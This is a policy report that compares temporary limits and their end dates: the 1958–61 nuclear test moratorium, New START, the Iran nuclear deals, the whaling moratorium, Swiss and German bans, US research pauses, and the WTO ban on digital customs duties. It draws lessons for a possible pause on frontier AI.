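| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

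Eisenhower extended the American pledge once, to the end of 1959, and let it run out. He announced on 29 December that the United States considered itself free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. So from January 1960 the moratorium had no end date and hardly any terms, and the three governments kept to it for another twenty months.

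American and Soviet weapons scientists kept working in the meantime. The Los Alamos laboratory ran very small experiments on the safety of American warheads, with nuclear yields too low for the government to count them as tests. Soviet scientists went on designing weapons they could not yet test. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961.

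Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume nuclear testing in the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union announced this on 30 August and tested on 1 September. On 30 October it set off the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. The United States began underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but was not ready to begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that he should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

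The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together averaged about 86 nuclear tests a year in 1957 and 1958, and about 62 a year from 1959 to 1962, counting the years without tests. Part of the earlier figure came from a rush to test before the moratorium began. Taken alone, 1962 looks like the second fear come true, because it had more nuclear tests than any other year in history.

The moratorium looks much worse when measured by explosive power. The tests of 1961 and 1962 account for more than half the yield of all atmospheric tests ever conducted, so the moratorium did not spare the world much fallout. It is hard to know how much of that yield the moratorium caused. The laboratories had accumulated two years of untested designs, but both countries had been moving to larger weapons anyway.

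The lack of a treaty probably contributed more to the collapse of the testing pause than the expired American deadline did. That deadline passed in 1959 and the pause lasted for most of two more years, so its expiry can't explain the collapse. Without a treaty, Khrushchev had no inspectors to expel and no withdrawal clause to invoke, and he could prepare in secret for weeks. The Soviet Union therefore gained a lead of several months in atmospheric testing, a small breakout that the United States was slow to match.

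The renewed testing also helped produce a lasting rule. Public alarm about fallout grew, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has no end date and bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. Testing moved underground, where the United States alone conducted 45 tests in 1964.

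### New START before and after February 2026

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, to prevent either from keeping spares that would let it quickly exceed the deployed limits. In the first data exchange, the United States declared 1,800 warheads and Russia 1,537, so Russia was already under the warhead limit and the United States had to cut.

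In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered to extend New START for less than the permitted five years, on conditions that Russia refused. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the full five years in early 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire. The treaty allowed no further extension, so the two countries had until February 2026 to negotiate a new one.

Much of New START had stopped working long before it ended, and some observers had begun to call it a "zombie" treaty. *Nukes Without Limits* (Dumbacher, 2026) reports that the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them, and the visits never resumed. In early 2023, Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind.

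That label is too strong, because the central limits still seem to have held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) quotes American assessments that Russia did not exceed them on a large scale after its suspension, although it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both governments also planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. They mostly kept to those limits for three years, although neither could inspect the other's forces on site.

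In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that he wanted a new and better treaty. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

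Since February 2026, no treaty has capped American and Russian strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the first such gap since 1972, but there was also one from 1977 to 1994. Both governments had promised restraint before the old limits expired in 1977, while only Russia had done so before they expired in 2026.

Either country could expand quickly because New START limited the warheads on missiles and not those in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add:

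| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400, over several years | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

If both countries loaded every warhead they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely. Loading the maximum onto submarines would leave commanders with fewer options in a war, and the Pentagon is already struggling with delays to its new missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began adding warheads.

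By March 2026 the visible steps toward a build-up were still small. Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty, with work to start after 1 March. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the United States could draw on its stored warheads if the president ordered it. Dumbacher expected a modest increase in deployed weapons over the coming years. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) described a build-up as possible but by no means inevitable.

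American officials had begun preparing for a possible expansion of the nuclear force while New START was still in effect, mainly because of China. China's arsenal is growing fast, and the treaty did not cover it. In 2023 a bipartisan commission recommended options for expansion. In 2024 a White House official said that the country might need more deployed weapons within a few years, though Biden's nuclear guidance that year did not order an increase.

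Bad relations explain why Washington and Moscow did not negotiate a successor to New START. Separately, the treaty's end date allowed its limits to lapse without anyone in Washington having to decide to end them or defend that decision. Under a treaty of unlimited duration, a president who wanted more warheads would have had to announce a withdrawal, give three months' notice and take the blame. The United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty, so even a permanent New START might not have survived.

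### The interim nuclear deal with Iran

Iran's two nuclear deals ended in opposite ways. The first, the Joint Plan of Action, was an interim agreement that Iran signed on 24 November 2013 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. It ran for six months from 20 January 2014, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent.

It dealt mainly with enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 5 percent, to dilute or convert its stock of nearly 20 percent uranium, and to stop expanding its enrichment plants. In return, it got limited relief from sanctions.

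The negotiators missed their first deadline in July 2014 and extended the interim agreement to November. They missed the November deadline too, extended the agreement to the end of June 2015, and then needed two more weeks. Each time, a lapse would have hurt both sides. Iran was receiving about $700 million a month of its own frozen money during the extensions, and the six powers did not want Iran to start adding centrifuges again. The interim limits held until the full agreement took effect on 16 January 2016, about two years after they began.

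### The end dates of the 2015 deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 had a series of end dates. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and could have produced enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The new limits were meant to lengthen that time to at least a year.

| Limit or inspection measure | Due to end | When Iran stopped complying |
|---|---|---|
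| 5,060 older centrifuges enriching uranium | January 2026 | January 2020 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg | January 2031 | July 2019 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | January 2031 | November 2019 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | January 2036 | February 2021 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 | February 2021 |

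Opponents argued that Iran could wait for the sunset clauses to take effect and then lawfully build an industrial enrichment programme, with its economy restored. Supporters answered that fifteen years was a long time, and that Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons would never expire.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, before any of the limits in the table had expired. He called the sunset clauses unacceptable. European diplomats had spent that spring trying to negotiate a supplementary agreement that would satisfy him, and the end dates were the hardest part. The dates did some damage long before they arrived because they gave opponents a reason to treat the deal as already failing. Trump also objected to the money Iran received and to the fact that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's armed allies. He had campaigned against the deal in 2016,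 and he might well have left even if its limits had been permanent.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the strikes on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. The 2015 terms would have limited its entire stockpile to 300 kg at 3.67 percent until 2031. Iran might have expanded its stockpile after that date anyway, but the American withdrawal brought the buildup forward by several years.

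One end date did shape events directly. The United Nations resolution behind the deal let any remaining party restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto, but that power would expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors and returned to talks. They had already started the thirty-day process for restoring sanctions on 28 August, and Iran's response did not satisfy them. The sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before the deadline. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. Without the deadline, the three governments could have kept threatening to restore sanctions for longer before doing so.

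American and Iranian officials were holding indirect talks again in February 2026, while the United States assembled a strike force in the Persian Gulf. A central dispute was whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, a question that comes before how long a limit should last. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association expected no deal if Trump insisted on zero enrichment, because Iran sees enrichment as a national right and would not give it up.

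## What became of temporary bans on civilian technologies?

Governments stopped commercial whaling pending a review due by 1990, and the ban is still in force. Switzerland adopted a five-year ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, which will have lasted 25 years when its current term ends. By contrast, biologists lifted a pause on some genetic-engineering experiments after about seven months, and a worldwide ban on taxing digital imports lapsed in March 2026 although nearly every government wanted to extend it.

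*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* sorts technology moratoriums into two types, those quickly lifted and those that later become indefinite bans in law. Some cases fit neither type. The whaling and Swiss bans are still formally provisional after decades, and a US pause on funding risky virus research, which the essay counts as quickly lifted, came back in 2025.

| Ban | Stated purpose | Original term | If nobody acted | What happened |
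|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling (agreed 1982) | Assess whale stocks | None, but a review by 1990 | Ban continued | Still in force |
| GM crops in Switzerland (2005) | Keep farms GM-free while research went on | Five years | Ban lapsed | Renewed five times, now until the end of 2030 |
| Older reactors in Germany (2011) | Review safety after the Fukushima accident | Three months | Reactors could restart | Parliament closed them for good, and the last newer reactors shut in 2023 |
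| New reactors in California (1976) | Wait for a way to dispose of nuclear waste | Until that condition is met | Ban continued | Still in force in 2025 |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Evaluate the hazards | Until scientists had evaluated or contained them | Pause continued | Lifted in 1975 under safety rules |
| US funding for some virus research (2014) | Assess the risks and write a policy | Until the policy was ready | Pause continued | Lifted in 2017, with a new pause from 2025 |
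| Customs duties on electronic transmissions (1998) | Keep digital trade duty-free while governments studied it | Until the next ministerial conference | Ban lapsed | Renewed for 28 years, expired in March 2026 |

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty, adopted the ban in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The ban set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest.

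Several supporters described the whaling moratorium as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects their statements, including a British one from 1981 that asked for "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". The clause only requires members to *consider* new catch limits, though Morishita, a Japanese government researcher who favours whaling, reads it as requiring the commission to set them. Setting new limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, according to the treaty text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), so a little over a quarter of the voters can keep the ban in place.

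The review took longer than planned. The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for setting safe catches, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners’ meeting* (2002). The commission accepted the method but decided that whaling could not resume without an inspection scheme. In 2002 its members were still arguing over how many international observers to use, how to track whaling ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. Those talks deadlocked in 2006.

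In the same year the commission adopted, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. That majority could have reopened whaling under a simple-majority rule, but lifting the moratorium required three-quarters of the votes, so it stayed in place.

In 2010, the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a compromise. For ten years, the IWC would have accepted and managed some whaling, the whaling countries would have cut their catches substantially, and the moratorium clause would have stayed in place. Morishita blames the plan's failure on campaigners and Australian media who presented it as the end of the moratorium, and argues that they turned down a deal that would have saved whales. But campaigners had some reason for caution, since a ten-year permission could easily have become as hard to end as the ban.

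Support for the ban has since grown. *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, reports a 2024 vote of 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the ban. With that split, opponents would have needed about three times as many votes to lift it. In October 2026, at a meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). A plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed at the same meeting, as it had several times before. The three-quarters rule makes it hard to adopt new restrictions as well as to remove old ones.

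Scheduled reviews have not ended the IWC's regional bans either. The commission was due to review its Indian Ocean sanctuary in 2002. It kept the sanctuary and never discussed setting another review date, according to a footnote in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018). The Southern Ocean sanctuary comes up for review every ten years. Outside experts commissioned for the first review, in 2004, concluded that the sanctuary had no ecological justification, but it stayed in place.

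The moratorium has never covered every whaling country. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule*, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time to avoid being bound. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway and Russia did not. Japan kept killing whales under scientific research permits, left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, as Digital Journal reports. Iceland also hunts commercially, under a reservation it made when it rejoined the commission in 2002.

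Even so, the ban has held for most of the world. Norway, Iceland and Japan have killed around 45,000 whales since it began, according to *Commercial Whaling Opposition* by IFAW, another campaign group. That is a little over 1,100 a year, compared with nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The moratorium did not cause the whole decline, because catches had already fallen a long way before 1982 as whales grew scarce and quotas tightened.

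### Switzerland's crops and Germany's reactors

Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on commercial GM crops in November 2005, with about 56 percent in favour. Field trials for research could continue, and companies could still apply to import GM food. If the ban lapsed, ordinary regulation would resume, and growers would need a permit under the country's gene technology law.

Parliament has never let the ban lapse, moving its end date to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now 2030. The reasons have changed. The first extension was meant to give a national research programme time to finish. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from GM plants as such, but parliament extended the ban anyway. Later debates turned to keeping GM and conventional crops apart, and then to whether newer gene-editing methods should have separate rules.

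Elected politicians renewed the ban repeatedly and openly, in a country where citizens can gather signatures to force a referendum on a new law. Swiss voters and most farmers' groups seem to have wanted the ban. If so, its long life is evidence that the public's preference lasted, and only weak evidence for what critics of a temporary pause worry about, which is that repeated renewals put a ban beyond anyone's control.

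Germany's nuclear moratorium ended on schedule, but a permanent law replaced it. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government suspended a recent decision to let reactors run longer, and the authorities ordered the seven oldest to shut for three months. The national Reactor Safety Commission reviewed the plants and found them fairly robust, but a separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade.

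On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close those seven reactors and one other permanently and to shut the remaining nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The three-month moratorium played a limited part in Germany's exit from nuclear power. A 2002 law had already set the country on course to leave nuclear power in the early 2020s, and Merkel's coalition had postponed that exit only months before Fukushima. The moratorium gave the government a way to reverse that unpopular decision, and the closures that followed largely restored the older plan. The temporary shutdown did make a restart harder to justify politically, but the government had the votes to pass the same law with the reactors running.

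### California's waste condition

California's ban on new nuclear power plants has no end date. A 1976 law bars the state's energy commission from approving a plant until the commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Legislators passed the law while campaigners were seeking support for a stricter measure, which voters rejected that June. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state could act on economic grounds.

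The condition looked achievable at the time. In 1982 Congress ordered a national repository, and the government was supposed to start taking waste in 1998. The government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the state fought the project, and federal funding stopped around 2011. The United States still had no permanent repository for this waste in 2025.

A San Diego utility abandoned its Sundesert nuclear project in 1978, after the energy commission found that no disposal technology met the test and the legislature declined to grant an exemption. After that, there were few projects for the ban to block. Costs were rising, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and for decades hardly any American utility ordered a reactor, even in states with no ban.

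### Two pauses on biological research

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours. The request had no legal force. It applied until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

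About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. As the experiments proved safer than people had feared, NIH relaxed the rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed only basic precautions. The guidelines are still in force, decades after those fears eased. They bind institutions that take NIH money, so private companies without it were not covered, although many followed the guidelines voluntarily.

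The later pause covered gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that could make a virus deadlier or better at spreading. A smaller pause preceded it in January 2012, when about forty influenza researchers declared a 60-day halt to work on making bird flu more transmissible between mammals, and then kept it going for a year.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a policy. It affected 21 projects, and NIH made exceptions for ten of them. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a health department panel began reviewing the most dangerous proposals before they could be funded.

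That system was much less durable than the recombinant DNA guidelines. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics complained that NIH chose them. The COVID-19 pandemic made the field politically toxic. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write another policy, a deadline they missed.

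### The ban on digital customs duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to continue not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. Unlike the other bans, this one restricts what governments may do to a technology, not the technology itself. It is still a useful comparison because members had to renew it so often. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that they usually extended it at ministerial conferences, held about every two years, and that every extension needed consensus.

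The moratorium lapsed twice in its early years, after conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other matters. Nobody objected to it, and members restored it in 2001 and 2004. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) therefore wrongly calls the latest expiry the first.

Renewal became harder as digital trade grew. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and other developing countries threatened to block renewal because they worried about lost tariff revenue and their freedom to make policy. Members compromised on an expiry date in March 2024, which ministers could extend. The next version, agreed in 2024, would end by 31 March 2026 and no longer mentioned an extension.

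By the time ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States had given up its demand for a permanent ban, and India and South Africa were no longer insisting that the ban expire. The remaining dispute was over whether to extend it to the end of 2030, as the United States wanted, or for two years, as Brazil and Türkiye wanted. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members had accepted the longer extension and that Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. Brazil could argue that the United States blocked the shorter one. The moratorium expired because its supporters could not agree on how long to renew it.

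In May Türkiye announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the moratorium as still lapsed after a meeting in October 2026. At the end of November no area of WTO negotiations had returned to substantive talks, and the next ministerial conference was not due until 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Members could renew the moratorium before then, as they did between conferences in 2004.

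Agreements among smaller groups have partly replaced it. A coalition of 23 members promised not to charge each other these duties from 8 May 2026. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that another 67 are putting into effect an electronic commerce agreement that includes a lasting ban among themselves, although other members have blocked the WTO from formally recognizing it. Jose did not expect a sudden wave of new duties, because customs officers have no easy way to tax a download. Many countries may continue not to charge the duties even without a worldwide rule.

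### Who has to act at the deadline?

What would happen by default, if nobody acted, matched the outcome for whaling, California and digital duties, but not for the other four cases. The Swiss and German bans were due to lapse but became lasting. Both research pauses would have continued by default, but people ended them.

The explanation is better if it includes how many members must agree to depart from the default. Ending the whaling ban takes three-quarters of the votes, so the majority of the IWC that declared the moratorium unnecessary in 2006 could not lift it. Renewing the ban on digital duties took the consent of all 166 WTO members, so it was not extended in 2026 even though almost all of them wanted an extension.

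In other cases, a much smaller group could decide. Parliamentary majorities were enough in Switzerland and Germany, California's legislature could repeal the 1976 law in any year, and the US government could start and stop its own funding. Under rules like these, the default matters much less than what the decision-makers want.

The consensus rule also doesn't explain why the WTO ban expired when it did. Members had renewed the ban for 28 years under the same rule, so something else must have changed by 2026.

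### Can the condition for resuming be met?

California's ban is the best evidence that a condition can make a temporary measure last indefinitely. Lifting it requires a federal repository, which neither the state nor a company that wants to build a reactor can build. The people involved in the two research pauses could meet the conditions themselves. Berg's colleagues could design safer laboratories, and the White House only had to finish its own review and write a policy.

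But legislators can drop a condition that nobody has met. Wisconsin had a similar ban, also tied to having a place for nuclear waste, and repealed it in 2016. Kentucky loosened its waste condition the following year. The United States had no repository in either year, but unlike in California, enough legislators in both states wanted the option of new reactors.

A ban may also continue after its condition is met. The IWC's scientists produced the catch-limit method, but the commission then insisted on inspections. Swiss researchers answered the question their programme was set, but parliament found other reasons to wait. Germany closed reactors that had passed a safety review.

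The governments involved may have acted in good faith. A reliable method for setting quotas is of little use if whalers can cheat on them, so asking for inspections was reasonable. Some governments had also never accepted whaling at all, and the IWC's own account lists disagreement over whether whaling is acceptable among the reasons for the 1982 decision. When supporters of a ban have several reasons for it but the text mentions only one, resolving that one will not change many votes.

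So a ban can last because its condition is impossible to meet, but meeting a condition ends a ban only if the people who decide are then willing to accept the activity. Berg and his colleagues were willing, since they had always meant to go back to work.

### Who bears the cost?

The harm a ban does, and to whom, explains some of what the other two explanations do not. Most IWC members have no whaling industry, so they lose nothing by voting for the ban. Morishita describes severe hardship in four Japanese coastal communities, Abashiri, Ayukawa, Wada and Taiji, whose requests for a small quota the commission rejected year after year. Swiss farmers could sell their produce as GM-free and had few GM varieties suited to their fields. The scientists who declared the recombinant DNA pause also suffered from it and had the main say in how it ended.

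The rising-cost explanation fits the WTO case well for most of its history. Jose notes that the commitment cost governments little in 1998, when companies traded few products digitally, and that several developing countries later came to see it as threatening their tariff revenue. By 2022 they were ready to use their vetoes. The explanation fits the final stage less well, because India and South Africa had softened their positions by 2026 and the last deadlock was over the length of the extension.

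Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest counterexample. It imposed large losses on four big energy companies with expensive lawyers and good political connections. They went to court and in 2021 secured about 2.4 billion euros in compensation, but they did not get their reactors back. A ban's cost seems to matter less than whether those who bear it have a say in ending the ban. Any WTO member had such a say, because it could block a renewal.

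The gain-of-function pause is harder to classify. The affected virologists lobbied against it and won exceptions, but they were few and did not control the decision. Officials lifted the pause mainly for public health reasons, arguing that the work helps countries prepare for pandemics.

### Do rivals outside the ban gain?

The whaling moratorium has lasted even though Norway and Japan kept hunting. Few other countries have followed them back into whaling, because there is little money in it. Norway allowed its whalers to kill 1,641 minke whales in 2026, and they killed 418, about a quarter of the quota, according to Marine Connection (2026), a charity that also reports falling demand for the meat. Iceland lowered its quotas in 2026 and was expecting a bill to ban commercial whaling altogether, according to Humane World for Animals' *Iceland will allow up to 318 whales to be killed this summer*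 (2026).

Outsiders gained more from Germany's decision. France kept its reactors, and in 2023 Germany imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about twenty years, but Germany's reactors stayed shut. Farmers in North and South America grew GM crops on a huge scale throughout the Swiss ban, and that did not persuade the Swiss parliament to lift it either. The explanation therefore fails on a simple reading.

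The research pauses give it a little support. Laboratories in the 1970s were competing for discoveries that would found an industry, and some would probably have been tempted to break a long pause, but the pause ended before this was tested. The 2014 pause left foreign and privately funded laboratories free to continue, but there is no good evidence that their progress persuaded the US government to lift it.

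None of the lasting bans is a good test of the explanation, though. A country that gave up whaling, GM maize or new reactors lost some income, but it could import the product or do without it, and countries that continued could not use their lead to dominate it. The interwar naval treaties carried more of that risk, and a single rival's departure was enough to end the limits for everyone. An outsider that kept building frontier AI during a pause might gain much more than Norway has gained by continuing to hunt whales.

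## Does the end date itself explain what happened?

The end date alone explains little. Of the sixteen temporary limits compared below, nine had an expiry date throughout, and those nine had very different outcomes. Germany made its reactor shutdown permanent by law, the Swiss parliament keeps renewing its ban on genetically modified crops, New START lapsed without an immediate nuclear build-up, the naval treaties were followed by a naval arms race, and the 2015 Iran deal collapsed early.

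It is also hard to tell how much an end date affected an agreement's fate, because the reasons governments chose the date may also have affected the outcome. For example, a government that expects its interests to change may insist on an end date, and the same change may later lead it to abandon the agreement.

### Why governments choose end dates

Governments sign agreements without knowing exactly how much each of them will gain. Koremenos modelled this problem in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In the model, the parties learn from experience how the agreement divides the gains. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they benefit from a short first term and a renegotiation once they know more.

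Renegotiation is less useful when there is a lot of noise, which in the model means variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Noise makes it hard to learn how the agreement is working. The Interim Agreement had this problem, because Soviet warhead numbers might have risen just as fast without it.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats an end date as a kind of insurance against events that nobody can predict or control. This implies that governments will choose finite terms more often when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when finite terms are burdensome, for example because renegotiation is expensive.

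A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose an agreement gives a state a benefit of 10 a year for five years. For the next five years it gives either 10 a year, with probability 1 − p, or −20 a year, with probability p. A binding ten-year term is then worth, on average:

50 + 5 × [10(1 − p) − 20p] = 100 − 150p

If the term ends after five years, the state can renew in the good case and leave in the bad one. Suppose it pays a renegotiation cost, c, either way. The five-year term is then worth:

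50 + 50(1 − p) − c = 100 − 50p − c

The finite term is better whenever c is less than 100p. With a one-in-five chance of the bad outcome, the binding term is worth 70 and the finite one 90 − c, so the finite term is better if renegotiating lowers its value by less than 20. A risk-averse state would accept a larger reduction, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

If p is above two-thirds, the binding term has a negative value for the state, which would refuse to sign it. The state might still sign the five-year version, so an end date can make an agreement possible. However, the example covers only one party's payoffs. The state's partner might gain during the same years in which the state loses 20, and would then lose out if the state left.

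Italy made a similar argument during the talks on the NPT, the case study in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that withdrew with six months' notice.

### What the treaty sample shows

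Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of treaties. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a version of the sample with 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One group of coders judged the problem each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded its terms. An agreement counted as highly uncertain if shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or if it was very unclear how it would work in practice. About 60 percent of the agreements met that test, and the data strongly supported the prediction that such agreements would tend to have end dates.

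The pattern also appears across subjects. In an earlier version of the sample, with 145 agreements, Koremenos found high uncertainty in 80 percent of economic agreements and 48 percent of environmental ones. The later book reports end dates in similar shares of each, over 80 percent and just over half. Uncertainty affected 17 of the 25 security agreements (68 percent) in the earlier version, so the theory predicts that end dates should be common there too, although 25 agreements is a small sample.

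The sampling rules affect how these results apply to arms control. An extended agreement counts once, while a renegotiated one counts as new, so New START and its 2021 extension would be one agreement, but START I and New START would be two. The sample also leaves out informal agreements, so it would miss the parallel promises that preserved the Interim Agreement's limits after 1977.

These tests cover which terms governments choose. They do not show that an end date makes cooperation last longer, a claim Koremenos supports mainly with case studies. The best case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both sides sign, and later agreements changed the shares, cutting Brazil's from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent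 in 1983.

Members suspended the coffee agreements' quotas in July 1989 after failing to agree on new ones, and coffee prices fell sharply. Koremenos's argument that the agreements ended because they had solved the problem is therefore generous. Still, members had cooperated for more than twenty-five years under a series of temporary agreements, which is good evidence that an end date need not make cooperation short.

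The 2019 essay was a reply to Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar who had found that US treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, which presidents conclude without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He took this as a sign of stronger commitment. Koremenos objected that his method counts an agreement that ended on schedule as if it had died, and compared this to counting a patient as lost because a broken limb had healed and the hospital visits had stopped.

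The objection is fair, and it applies equally to people who see every expired arms treaty as a failure. Expiry doesn't prove success either, because the outcome depends on how the parties act afterwards.

### Other reasons for the choice of term

Past dealings between governments may affect both the terms they choose and how well they keep to those terms. Copelovitch and Putnam, in *Design in Context* (2014), argue that theories like Koremenos's leave out whether the partners already have agreements with each other. They test whether existing agreements affect a new one's time limits, exit clauses and rules for handling disputes.

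Their challenge matters for any comparison of treaties with and without end dates. If governments with a good record together are more willing to sign open-ended treaties, those treaties may last longer because of that record. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would then wrongly attribute the difference to the missing end date.

Expected shifts in power could have a similar effect. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), a state that expects to become stronger gives up more by accepting terms that are hard to escape, so it will often want a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a sunset clause. End dates may therefore be more common in agreements where the balance of power is about to change, and those agreements would be fragile with or without an end date.

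Negotiators may also choose an end date to reach agreement faster. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that, in a random sample of agreements, those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate. The paper draws on the political scientist James Fearon's theory that each side has more reason to hold out for better terms if a deal will last a long time.

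Renegotiation can easily use up the time a temporary agreement saves. If an open-ended deal takes two years to negotiate and a temporary one takes one, a single year-long renegotiation cancels the saving. Renegotiation can also take longer than the original talks. The United States and the Soviet Union needed about two and a half years to negotiate SALT I, and then seven more to reach SALT II. Difficult subjects could also explain part of the difference in negotiating time, if governments tend to choose open-ended terms for them.

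### Can the parties check on each other?

Whether an agreement holds may depend on how well each side can detect cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They argue that inspectors may see too much, since a visit that confirms a military base has no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack it.

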